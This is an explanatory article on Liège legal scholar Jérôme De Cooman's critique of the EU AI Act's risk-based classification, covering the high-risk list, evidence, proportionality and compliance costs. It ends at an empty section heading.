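# Jérôme De Cooman on risk-based regulation and compliance under the EU AI Act

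## The AI Act's risk levels and De Cooman's work on them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It takes a risk-based approach, in which the legal duties on an AI system grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm it may cause. Jérôme De Cooman, a legal scholar at the University of Liège in Belgium, has written about the Act since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. He supports regulating AI by risk, but he finds the Act's list of high-risk uses arbitrary and the evidence for it thin. He also doubts that technical standards can settle how much harm to fundamental rights is acceptable.

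De Cooman took a master's degree in law at Liège in 2017 and one in management in 2018, the year he joined the Liège Competition and Innovation Institute (LCII), according to his LCII profile, *DE COOMAN Jérôme*. He defended his doctoral thesis, *The AI Act as a regulatory framework for technology* (2024), on 31 May 2024. His supervisors were Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel of Liège and Nicolas Petit of the European University Institute in Florence. Only the abstract is openly available. He is now a "premier assistant" in EU law at Liège. JUST-AI JMCE, a Liège research centre on justice and AI, translates this title as "Research Professor" on its *Governance Board* page. For 2026–27 he also teaches the University of Liège's *Advanced European Artificial Intelligence Law* course. Much of his other work is on competition law, particularly pricing algorithms that may learn to keep prices high without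 any agreement between firms.

### Four levels

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring, where someone rates people on their behaviour or character and the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The next level is high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies may sell or use these only if the systems meet the Act's requirements. Article 50 sets transparency duties for certain systems. For example, a customer-service chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no design requirements for other systems, such as spam filters, but data protection, consumer and liability law still apply.

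The risk levels can overlap, so the pyramid often used to depict them is slightly misleading. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to disclose that it is a chatbot. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the base for many systems, are not part of the pyramid. The Act regulates them by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

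The AI Act's maximum fines only partly follow its risk levels. A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching either the main duties on high-risk systems or the transparency duties.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first depends on product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans typically qualifies because it counts as a medical device of a class that needs an outside check. In the Commission's proposal, the list of product laws was Annex II, because Annex I listed AI techniques that helped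 to define artificial intelligence. The legislator dropped the list of techniques, and the list of product laws became Annex I. De Cooman's earlier articles use the proposal's numbering, so the product list they call Annex II is Annex I in the adopted Act.

The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services, including credit scoring
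- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area the annex lists particular uses, so a system is not high-risk merely because a school or a court runs it. Article 6(3) of the adopted Act also adds an exception that the proposal lacked. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exception does not apply to any system that profiles people.

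De Cooman's best-known objection is to concluding that a system is not high-risk because the legislator left it off this list. He calls this the Humpty Dumpty fallacy.

### A recruitment system under the Act

Suppose that a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and that a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff. The software company is the provider, since it developed the system and places it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, a professional user of the system. (The 2021 proposal said "user".)

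The AI Act does not ban ranking applications. If the company added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, that feature would fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Commission reads as covering recruitment. The tool is on the Annex III list of high-risk systems, because the employment heading covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. A program that only converted CVs into a common format could probably use the exemption in Article 6(3). This tool remains high-risk because it evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling.

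Articles 9 to 15 then set the requirements for the system itself.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risk throughout the system's life: identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remainder is acceptable | Find out whether gaps in a career push down the scores of women who took parental leave |
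| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Check whether past hiring decisions carry old discrimination into the ranking |
| 11 | Draw up technical documentation before sale | Describe the design, the data and the tests so that an authority can judge compliance |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Keep a trace of each ranking |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions, including the system's known limits | State for which jobs and languages the company tested the tool |
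| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Let a recruiter question and override a score |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare the tool's accuracy, and resist applicants who hide keywords in white text |

Nearly all of this work falls on the provider. The software company must also run a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents. For most of Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment by checking its own system against the requirements, without an outside body. It can rely on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.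 A system that meets them is presumed to comply.

The supermarket chain has fewer duties. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the chain controls the input data, it must ensure that they suit the tool's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant rejected because of the ranking can ask the chain to explain the tool's role in the decision.

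Article 27 requires some deployers, chiefly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. A municipal hospital that bought the same tool would have to make this assessment, but the supermarket chain would not, even though its applicants run the same risk of an unfair ranking.

If the chain put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it, Article 25 would make the chain the provider, responsible for everything in the table above.

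### From ethics guidelines to the 2026 amendment

EU policy on AI began with non-binding texts. On 8 April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In the 2020 article *Ethique et intelligence artificielle*, De Cooman examined how companies can exploit such guidelines. They may, for instance, move their research to countries with lax ethical standards or use a debate about ethics to hold off legislation. He still thought an ethical approach was worth having alongside law.

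The Commission turned to binding rules in its White Paper of 19 February 2020, which already framed them in terms of risk, and published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. After negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

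The AI Act's first formal amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that this amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, introduced new prohibited practices and several simplifications. It also postponed the high-risk requirements. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment tool and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

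De Cooman's writings address different versions of the Act, so each argument has to be read against the version available when he wrote it. His single-author article of 2022 is about the proposal. A second article, written with his Liège colleague Ljupcho Grozdanovski, appeared in 2023, while the institutions were still negotiating. He defended the thesis ten days after the Council's vote. Lecture slides from 2023 and 2025 fill some of the gaps, though they give conclusions more often than reasons.

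### The graded model

De Cooman's view of regulation predates the AI Act proposal. He and Petit set it out in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, which they released as a working paper in October 2020 and published as a handbook chapter in 2021. In the working paper, they sort existing thinking about AI law into four models and find a characteristic failure in each (Petit and De Cooman, 2020).

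Lawyers who follow the "black letter" model apply existing law to AI. Because they lack real cases, they borrow from science fiction, and the authors remark that lawyers who had legislated on that basis would have produced a detailed but useless law of flying cars. The "emergent" model treats AI as something new that needs its own law. But AI mostly imitates what people do, so a special law for robot gardeners would largely repeat the law that governs human ones. The problems with the ethical model are the abuses De Cooman described in 2020 and the fact that people disagree about ethics.

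The remaining approach, risk regulation, tries to lower the probability or scale of harm in advance. It relies on statistical evidence, or on precaution where science cannot supply any. It fails when it leads to knee-jerk bans. The authors argue that after the 2011 Fukushima accident, some countries with little exposure to earthquakes gave up nuclear power and turned to fossil fuels. They expect that if an AI autopilot ever crashes an airliner, AI-operated planes will similarly be banned, despite evidence that flights under human control may be less safe.

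Their own proposal is a fifth model, in which the legal response depends on the externality, meaning the harm or benefit that an AI system brings to third parties. They distinguish three kinds:

1. *Discrete externalities* are personal, random, rare or endurable; one of these properties is enough. A gardening robot mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide. Existing law can deal with this afterwards, through the courts.
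2. *Systemic externalities* affect a sizeable part of the population, or are predictable, frequent or lasting. A general loss of privacy to data-hungry systems is an example. Here lawmakers should consider new rules, but test them in limited zones and measure costs and benefits before and after.
3. *"Existernalities"*, the authors' word for existential threats and opportunities, must be global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal all at once. Lawmakers may act against the threats in advance, without waiting for any experiment or accident.

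The argument for acting early on existential threats is that a regulator who acts against an empty threat wastes money and opportunities, while one who misses a real threat loses everything and leaves nobody to correct the mistake. The authors conclude that this asymmetry "excuses any and every type I error", meaning any action against an empty threat. That goes too far, because it would justify every ban whose supporters managed to call its target existential, including the knee-jerk bans the authors themselves warn against. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that focusing on "black swans", extreme events that nobody can predict, wastes time and resources, since they later describe existernalities as black swans.

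In his 2022 article, De Cooman restates the model as four grades of risk. He argues that the law should prohibit unsustainable risk, impose strict duties in advance for severe risk and weaker ones for medium risk, and deal with low risk after the event. This version is tidier than the one in the working paper and easier to apply to the Act, but differs from it in some respects. The working paper has three kinds of externality and no separate medium grade. It also lists "unsustainable" among the marks of a systemic externality, which calls for careful rule-making rather than an automatic ban.

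The restated model is much like the Act, with a ban at the top, duties in advance below it and ordinary law at the bottom. This similarity probably explains why De Cooman accepts the Act's basic design. The original model also gave weight to benefits, so a positive systemic externality could justify a subsidy or even immunity from liability, whereas the Act's classes depend on possible harm. In both versions of the model, a system's grade depends on its effects, so somebody must find out what they are. Petit and De Cooman concede that this can be hard even in a simple case. A self-driving car that seriously injures a bystander causes a rare and personal harm, which should make it discrete, but the accident also reveals a defect that worries society at large, and they cannot place it firmly in either category.

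## 2021–2022: objections to the Commission's list of high-risk uses

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission decided in advance which AI systems were high-risk, mostly by listing them. De Cooman (2022), in *Humpty Dumpty and High-Risk AI Systems*, criticises both the choice of systems and the complexity of the definition. The article, published in the *Market and Competition Law Review* in May 2022, focuses on how the proposal sorts AI systems into classes rather than on the duties attached to each class.

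### The Humpty Dumpty fallacy

The Commission used the word "risk" throughout the proposal without defining it. Instead, it gave exhaustive lists of high-risk systems. Any other system was "non-high-risk" unless the proposal banned it or imposed transparency duties on it. The Commission encouraged providers of non-high-risk systems to adopt the high-risk requirements.

De Cooman objects that leaving a system off a list does not show that its risk is low. He names the mistake after Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* that a word means whatever he chooses. A legislator can likewise choose what "high-risk" means in law, but that choice does not change how much harm a system causes.

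An unlisted system is not high-risk in the legal sense, because the list is exhaustive. But deciding whether it is likely to cause serious harm takes evidence about the system itself. Someone commits the fallacy only if they treat the system's absence from the list as that evidence. This may be why De Cooman writes only that the Commission "comes dangerously close" to the fallacy.

The Commission's own explanations of the Act make it easy to assume that every system in the lowest class is harmless. In October 2026 its AI Act web page still labelled that class "minimal or no risk". Many systems in the class are harmless, but it also contains any dangerous use that the legislator overlooked.

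The adopted Act added the missing definition in Article 3, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But this does not change the class of an unlisted system, however probable and severe its harm is.

De Cooman criticizes only the proposal's classification of systems. He argues that the high-risk requirements could have solved problems in systems the proposal did not cover.

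### Why legislators overlook risks

De Cooman attributes the gaps to the influence of public fear and well-known cases on legislators. This resembles the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when an example is easy to recall. Because legislators and regulators have limited time, overregulating familiar risks can leave others underregulated.

Several entries in Annex III do match famous cases. The annex covers recruitment, where Amazon abandoned a tool that marked down women's CVs, and public benefits, where the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. This does not show that the Commission chose badly. These cases became famous because people suffered real harm, so they are evidence of risk as well as a source of fear. The explanation is more convincing for omissions from the list,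 since a harm spread thinly over many people may never produce a famous case.

The proposal relied on voluntary codes of conduct for the systems left off the list, but De Cooman doubts these would work. Companies can exploit such codes in the same ways as the ethics guidelines he examined in 2020. A company that follows a code also pays for the testing and documentation, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Companies with the riskiest products would pay the most, so they have the least reason to sign up.

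### Recommender systems

De Cooman supports the argument with two kinds of AI system that the high-risk rules did not cover, although he thinks the problems they raise might count as high-risk in a different context.

The first is recommender systems for consumers, which determine which products, videos or posts a person sees first. They can influence what people buy or believe without their noticing. The proposal's high-risk list included software for advertising vacancies under its employment entry, so a system that selected which job advertisements a person saw could be high-risk. The list did not cover systems that selected loans or news stories in the same way.

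The Commission left recommender systems to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's then-pending law on online platforms. The DSA duty that De Cooman discusses applied only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a smaller shop or video site could use recommender systems without that duty.

The final DSA, which the EU adopted five months after his article, narrowed this gap. Article 27 requires all online platforms except small firms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. The largest platforms must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks these systems create. These duties answer part of his concern, but unlike the AI Act's requirements, they do not make a medium-sized platform test its training data for bias or arrange human oversight.

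### Screening for cartels

De Cooman's second example is software that competition authorities use to find cartels, which are secret agreements between companies to fix prices or share out markets. The software looks for suspicious patterns, such as bidders who seem to take turns winning public contracts. A match can lead to a dawn raid, an unannounced inspection of a company's offices.

One risk of cartel screening is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's output too much. An official who sees a company flagged as suspicious may stop looking for innocent explanations.

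False positives are a particular problem because cartels are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 public tenders are rigged, and the software catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 rigged tenders and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. An official who trusts the software because of its 90% detection rate will mostly investigate innocent companies.

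A feedback loop can then hide the cartels that the software misses. If the authority investigates only the industries that the software flags, it finds cartels only there. Those cases become the training data for the next version, which is therefore trained to flag the same industries. The authority may never investigate an industry that the first version did not flag, however many cartels it contains.

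De Cooman returned to the subject in a prize-winning competition law article. De Cooman (2023), in *Outsmarting Pac-Man with Artificial Intelligence*, groups the difficulties into a data, an algorithmic and a human challenge, and finds help for them in three of the proposal's high-risk requirements:

- *Data governance (Article 10)* would make developers check the training data, which is where a feedback loop does its damage. Article 15 of the proposal also dealt with feedback loops by name, for systems that continue to learn in use.
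- *Transparency (Article 13)* would require instructions that state the system's accuracy and help officials interpret its output. This would not reduce the number of false positives, but it would tell officials how little a single alarm proves.
- *Human oversight (Article 14)* would let officials override the output, and the article expressly mentioned automation bias.

These requirements were not binding on most cartel screening. Annex III covered software that law enforcement authorities use to detect, investigate or prosecute criminal offences, but a cartel is not a crime in much of the EU. Some member states, such as Ireland, can prosecute cartel members, whereas the Commission's fines on cartels are not criminal under EU law.

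In a conference paper presented in June 2022, De Cooman considered whether the law enforcement entries could cover cartel screening everywhere. European courts treat some fines as outside the "hard core" of criminal law but close enough to it for some of the guarantees of a criminal trial to apply. If competition fines fall into this group, one might argue that the entries do cover cartel screening everywhere. De Cooman (2022) rejects this argument in *Without Any Prejudice* because the context of the proposal rules it out. The recitals support this reading, since they kept the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities outside the law enforcement entries.

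The same screening software could therefore be high-risk in one member state and unregulated in another, depending on whether national law makes cartels a crime. De Cooman points out that this defeats the Act's main aim of harmonising the rules. The example is a stronger objection to the list than recommender systems are, because a false alarm leads to much the same inspection in both countries, so risk can't justify the difference in treatment.

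De Cooman criticises codes of conduct, but he recommends as a remedy that developers and users of cartel screening adopt the Act's requirements voluntarily. The two positions are compatible because a competition authority has a reason to comply that most companies lack. EU law obliges the Commission to state reasons for its decisions, and a company may challenge a decision if the Commission cannot explain why the software flagged the company. An online shop does not have to defend its recommendations in this way.

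### The case for a list

Both examples show how harm could occur but not how often it does. They are enough to refute the assumption that any unlisted system is low risk, though adding either system to the list would require more evidence. There are also good reasons for having a list.

The main reason for having a list is legal certainty, because a provider can compare its product with Annex III before spending money on compliance. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), counts De Cooman among the critics who find the criteria for high-risk systems too narrow, but explains that unclear criteria would force a provider either to follow strict rules that may not apply or to risk a penalty. He adds that the Act defines AI so broadly that imposing requirements on every system would be disproportionate. The Act therefore needs a class for the remaining systems, though the Commission does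 not have to call it "minimal or no risk".

Other laws also cover unlisted systems. Data protection law applies to a recommender system that uses personal data, and a company can ask the EU courts to annul an inspection that the Commission ordered without sufficient grounds. But the company has to bring that case itself, after the inspection, whereas the AI Act's requirements apply before anyone uses the system.

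Under Article 7, the Commission can also add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year. These provisions answer the objection that a list cannot keep up with technology, but only within the eight areas.

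The Commission's power to add to the list probably does not cover either of De Cooman's examples. Shopping recommendations do not fit any of the eight areas. Cartel screening sounds like law enforcement, but the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, so the non-criminal version seems to be outside that area too. To add them, the Commission would need the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

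### Cabral's alternative

Tiago Sérgio Cabral, a doctoral researcher at the University of Minho in Portugal, also starts from the restriction to eight areas in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* (2025). He would replace the list with a test that each provider applies to its own system, perhaps using an adapted version of the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. The result would decide whether the system was high-risk. The uses now in Annex III would be presumed high-risk unless the provider showed that an exemption applied. The separate route for regulated products would remain.

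A test would remove the legal basis for the Humpty Dumpty fallacy, since a system could no longer escape the high-risk class just because nobody had thought of it. Cabral also argues that a test would give companies more certainty than a list. A company that takes years to develop a product could run the test at the start, whereas a list may change before the product is ready. His example is general-purpose AI, for which the legislator created a new category late in the negotiations. A test might also encourage companies to add safeguards to stay below the threshold.

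The argument about certainty is only partly convincing. A list can change, but until it does, a company can tell whether its product is high-risk. When companies apply a test instead, an authority may later reject their conclusions, and two companies with similar products may reach different ones. Cabral's approach makes the law more stable but its application less predictable, which is a bad trade-off for a small company without a legal department.

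One objection is that providers would be judging their own products. Cabral replies that the presumption would keep protection at its present level for the listed uses, and that authorities could supervise the rest. But the presumption would not cover unlisted uses, which are the ones that concern De Cooman, and their providers would have a strong incentive to find a low risk. Still, these providers currently do not have to assess their systems under the AI Act at all, and even a biased assessment would give authorities a document to check.

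Cabral did not want the legislator to change the Act immediately, because companies had only just begun to prepare for it. He suggested waiting for the Commission's review, due by August 2028, in which it must consider whether Annex III needs new areas. He also feared that ordinary legislation would be too slow to deal with new risks. The 2026 amendment suggests that legislation can be fairly quick, since it took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it and included a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. But that harm had been widely publicized, so the speed is also consistent with De Cooman's view of what gets legislators' attention.

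### What changed after 2022

Parliament came closest to meeting De Cooman's objection in June 2023, when it adopted amendments that would have added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to Annex III. The entry covered only recommendations of content posted by users, so it would still have excluded product recommendations in an online shop. The negotiators dropped the entry from the final Act.

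The final AI Act kept another of Parliament's additions, which covers AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. It covers a recommender system only if the system's intended purpose is to influence voters, so one designed to keep people watching videos is not covered merely because it also changes how they vote.

Article 6(3) of the adopted Act addresses the opposite error by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The legislator thus accepted that a system's place on the list does not settle how risky it is, but acted on this only in the provider's favour, since Article 6(3) cannot add a dangerous unlisted system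 to the high-risk class.

The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that a provider relying on the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system. Gil Gasiola treats these exempt systems as a separate risk level because special rules apply to them. Oddly, the provider of an unlisted system does not have to document any such assessment, even if its system is more dangerous.

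Most recently, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. The guidelines interpret Article 6 and give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. They will not be legally binding, even in their final form. The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 July and, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

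The draft gives the existing entries a broad reading. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, can be high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses in its instructions and marketing. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting one system into several components that together influence a decision.

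The draft does not extend the list to new uses, though, and guidelines could not do so. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq correctly reports that a system whose intended purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III cannot be high-risk under that annex. An online shop's recommender system therefore remains outside Annex III however much harm it causes.

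## 2023–2024: evidence, proportionality and the aims of the Act

A legislator that lists high-risk uses in advance needs some evidence that those uses are risky. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) examine what evidence the Commission had when it drafted the proposal. They conclude that evidence played little part in the design and that the Commission drew the wrong inferences from what it had gathered.

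Their method comes from the law of evidence. A risk is a harm that has not happened yet, so a regulator must infer it from known facts, much as a court presumes that a woman's husband is the father of her child. The EU courts accept such a presumption if the facts behind it are clear, sufficient and consistent with each other. The authors apply a similar standard to the Commission, which they say should have used the best evidence available and understood what that evidence proved.

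### The public consultation

The Commission said it had analysed evidence for two years, and it listed a dozen sources, including a literature review and a collection of 132 AI use cases. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not access an external study on this list or five closed expert webinars. They therefore relied on the public consultations, mainly the one on the White Paper, which ran from February to June 2020 and drew 1,216 responses from 49 countries.

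This is a serious limitation. According to the legal research service DataGuidance, a supporting study published on the day of the proposal reviewed the existing evidence of AI's harm to fundamental rights and safety. It may be the external study that the authors could not obtain. If so, they judged the Commission's evidence without the document most likely to contain it.

The authors report these results from the consultation:

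| Question | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Does AI need new legislation? | 37.75% wanted it; 29.19% thought existing law might have gaps; 2.63% found existing law sufficient |
| Should new compulsory requirements apply only to high-risk systems? | 37.66% yes; 27.22% no; 18.17% had another opinion |
| Is the White Paper's approach to defining high risk right? | 21.63% yes; 4.52% no; 63.08% gave no answer |

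The percentages include people who skipped the question, which makes support look weaker than it was. The authors report that 37.75% of respondents, or 459 people, wanted new rules, while the news service Science|Business (2020) reported 42%, citing the Commission's own overview. Both figures can be right, because the Commission probably counted only the people who answered, and 459 is 42% of about 1,090. Skipped answers also explain the low support for the definition of high risk. More than four in five of those who said yes or no to that question said yes.

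In their written comments, respondents generally preferred separate rules for particular sectors to a single "horizontal" law covering all of them. The European Commission proposed a horizontal law anyway, which the authors treat as a leading example of the Commission disregarding evidence. But they do not say how many respondents made this comment, and they could not read the more than 450 position papers that respondents had attached. The Commission also examined a sectoral option in its impact assessment, so it considered the idea before rejecting it. The Act is not entirely horizontal either, since it leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

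The paper's criticism of the questions is more convincing. The Commission asked respondents whether they agreed with its definition of "high-risk", not what the term should mean. It also asked them to rate the importance of six requirements already proposed in the White Paper. Such questions can measure support for a plan, but they are unlikely to reveal a risk that the Commission had missed.

Respondents could also name the uses that worried them most. Their answers included recruitment tools, critical infrastructure, predictive policing and remote biometric identification, all of which the proposal regulated. They also included autonomous weapons, but the proposal excluded military systems.

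### Fact-neutrality

Grozdanovski and De Cooman use "fact-neutrality" to mean that evidence about actual risks played little part in the Act's design. They write that "relevant risks were those the EC [European Commission] said they were".

The Commission, for example, put systems that assess students on the high-risk list and cited three cases of discrimination, one in doctoral admissions at the University of Texas and two involving the grading algorithms that the UK and Ireland used in 2020. It gave no figures on how often such systems cause harm. The authors argue that one biased CV scanner does not show that all CV scanners are biased, just as one accident does not show that every self-driving car is dangerous.

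The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm was scarce, because there was little data and no system for monitoring AI. Its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. The board asked the Commission to substantiate the high-risk list and to explain how anyone could reliably identify high risks in complex and unpredictable systems. The board's second opinion, published in March 2021, was positive and no longer mentioned the list.

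The authors explain fact-neutrality mainly by the kind of harm the Act addresses. Laws on food or chemicals deal with physical harm, which scientists can often relate to a dose. The AI Act also deals with violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, for which nobody can set a maximum dose. The authors argue that the Commission therefore started from values and turned them into legal duties.

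This explains the content of the duties better than it explains the list of high-risk uses. The Act treats hiring software as high-risk but not software that selects which loans people see. A legislator can conclude from values alone that discrimination in hiring is wrong, but not that hiring software does more harm than the loan software. Researchers can often measure how frequent a rights violation is, even if nobody can measure how serious it is. For example, they can give a ranking tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the scores differ.

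The authors are also somewhat inconsistent about public opinion. They warn that it can exaggerate risks, such as the risk that machines will replace all human workers, but they criticise the Commission for departing from the opinions it collected. The criticism is fair where respondents had relevant knowledge, such as knowledge of gaps in the laws they work with. But a survey of people who chose to respond is weak evidence of how often AI causes harm, so the Commission had no reason to defer to it on that point.

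### Would the Act pass the proportionality test?

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties. The EU Court of Justice divides this principle of proportionality into three requirements. A measure must be suitable for its aim, must be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and must not have disadvantages that are excessive compared with the aim.

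The Commission presented the risk-based approach as proportionate because the strictest duties apply only to the riskiest systems. That is true only if systems are classified correctly. A provider whose harmless system is listed as high-risk bears compliance costs that protect nobody, so without evidence for the classification, no one can show that the burden is proportionate.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman take their standard of evidence partly from *Monsanto*, a 2011 case about France's suspension of a genetically modified maize. The Court held that a protective measure must not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" and required a risk assessment as complete as possible in the circumstances. Under that standard, three cases of discrimination would be a weak basis for a measure.

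However, *Monsanto* concerned one member state's emergency measure against a product already on the EU market, whereas the AI Act is general EU legislation. The authors cite other cases to show that the EU institutions also need evidence, but the institutions won the main ones. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), a producer of fuel additives challenged EU restrictions on them. The Court held that the institutions had to show they had considered all the relevant facts. It then accepted a parliamentary committee's report that drew on several studies, including one from a car manufacturers' association. The Commission's literature review, consultations and supporting study would probably meet that standard.

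The authors also point to Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Act's main legal basis. The article requires Commission proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumer protection to take account of new developments based on scientific facts. But it does not mention fundamental rights, for which evidence is hardest to obtain.

The Court gives the EU legislature wide discretion over political, economic and social choices, and annuls a measure of this kind only if it is manifestly inappropriate for its objective. It also allows the institutions to act before the seriousness of a risk is fully clear. A challenge to the whole high-risk regime would therefore probably fail. A challenge to a single entry in Annex III might have a better chance if the provider could show that the use was harmless and that the legislature had no evidence to the contrary.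 The argument is stronger as a criticism of how the Commission makes policy, because a court can uphold a law that has little evidence behind it.

### The cost of compliance

Proportionality also depends on how much the duties cost. According to estimates from the draft impact assessment, attached to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk application, with recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The draft described the benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". Even in its positive opinion, the board found that the Commission had not clearly justified its cost figures or given their sources.

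The estimates left out what could be the largest cost for a small company, a quality management system. The think tank CEPS (2021), which worked on the supporting study, estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said including this cost would be misleading because most companies that make AI already have such a system. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) also found that the Commission had excluded some cost categories that appeared in the study.

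The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, roughly CEPS's highest estimate for a new quality management system plus a year's maintenance. CEPS replied that a company bears the full cost only if it has no such system, and that compliance costs less for later products. Both sides have a point, because a manufacturer of medical devices already needs a quality management system under other EU law, but a start-up that sells recruitment software may have to build one from nothing.

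The total cost to the economy is even less certain, because it depends on how many systems are high-risk. The estimates assumed that these systems would account for 10% of investment in AI. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quotes an admission that the real share was unknown.

### From ethical principles to legal requirements

Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that the Act's requirements came from ethics rather than from evidence. The Commission's expert group had drawn four principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and developed them into seven non-binding requirements. The authors match six of these to articles of the proposal:

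| Ethical principle | Expert group's requirement | Article of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight | 14 (human oversight) |
| Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety | 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) |
| Prevention of harm | Privacy and data governance | 10 (data governance) |
| Fairness | Diversity and non-discrimination | 10 (data governance) |
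| Fairness | Accountability | 9 (risk management), 11 (technical documentation), 12 (record-keeping), 17 (quality management) |
| Explicability | Transparency | 13 (information for users) |

They leave out the seventh requirement, societal and environmental well-being, which they consider more a declaration of intent than the basis of an enforceable right.

Most of the matches are close, and Recital 27 of the adopted Act refers to the expert group's guidelines. The accountability row is weaker evidence of an ethical origin, because EU product-safety laws also require technical documentation and often quality management. The Commission could have taken those duties from product law instead.

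De Cooman's slides for a lecture in Paris in September 2023, *La réglementation de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2023), present the same table and describe the Act's approach as "risk-to-a-right". The Act is risk-based in structure because a system's risk class determines the duties that apply, but rights-based in content because those duties are there to protect fundamental rights. In the case of the recruitment tool, applicants have a right not to suffer discrimination, and the provider protects it by managing the risk that the tool will discriminate.

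Combining the two approaches leaves a gap in protection, because a right normally applies to everyone, whatever the size of the danger, while most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system that isn't listed as high-risk can violate the same right by discriminating, but the Act does not require its provider to test it for bias.

The 2021 proposal also protected people without giving them rights of their own, unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In 2023, Parliament proposed a right to an explanation of individual decisions. De Cooman's slides cite this as a sign that the Act was expressing fundamental rights. The right became Article 86 of the adopted Act.

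### Market or protection first?

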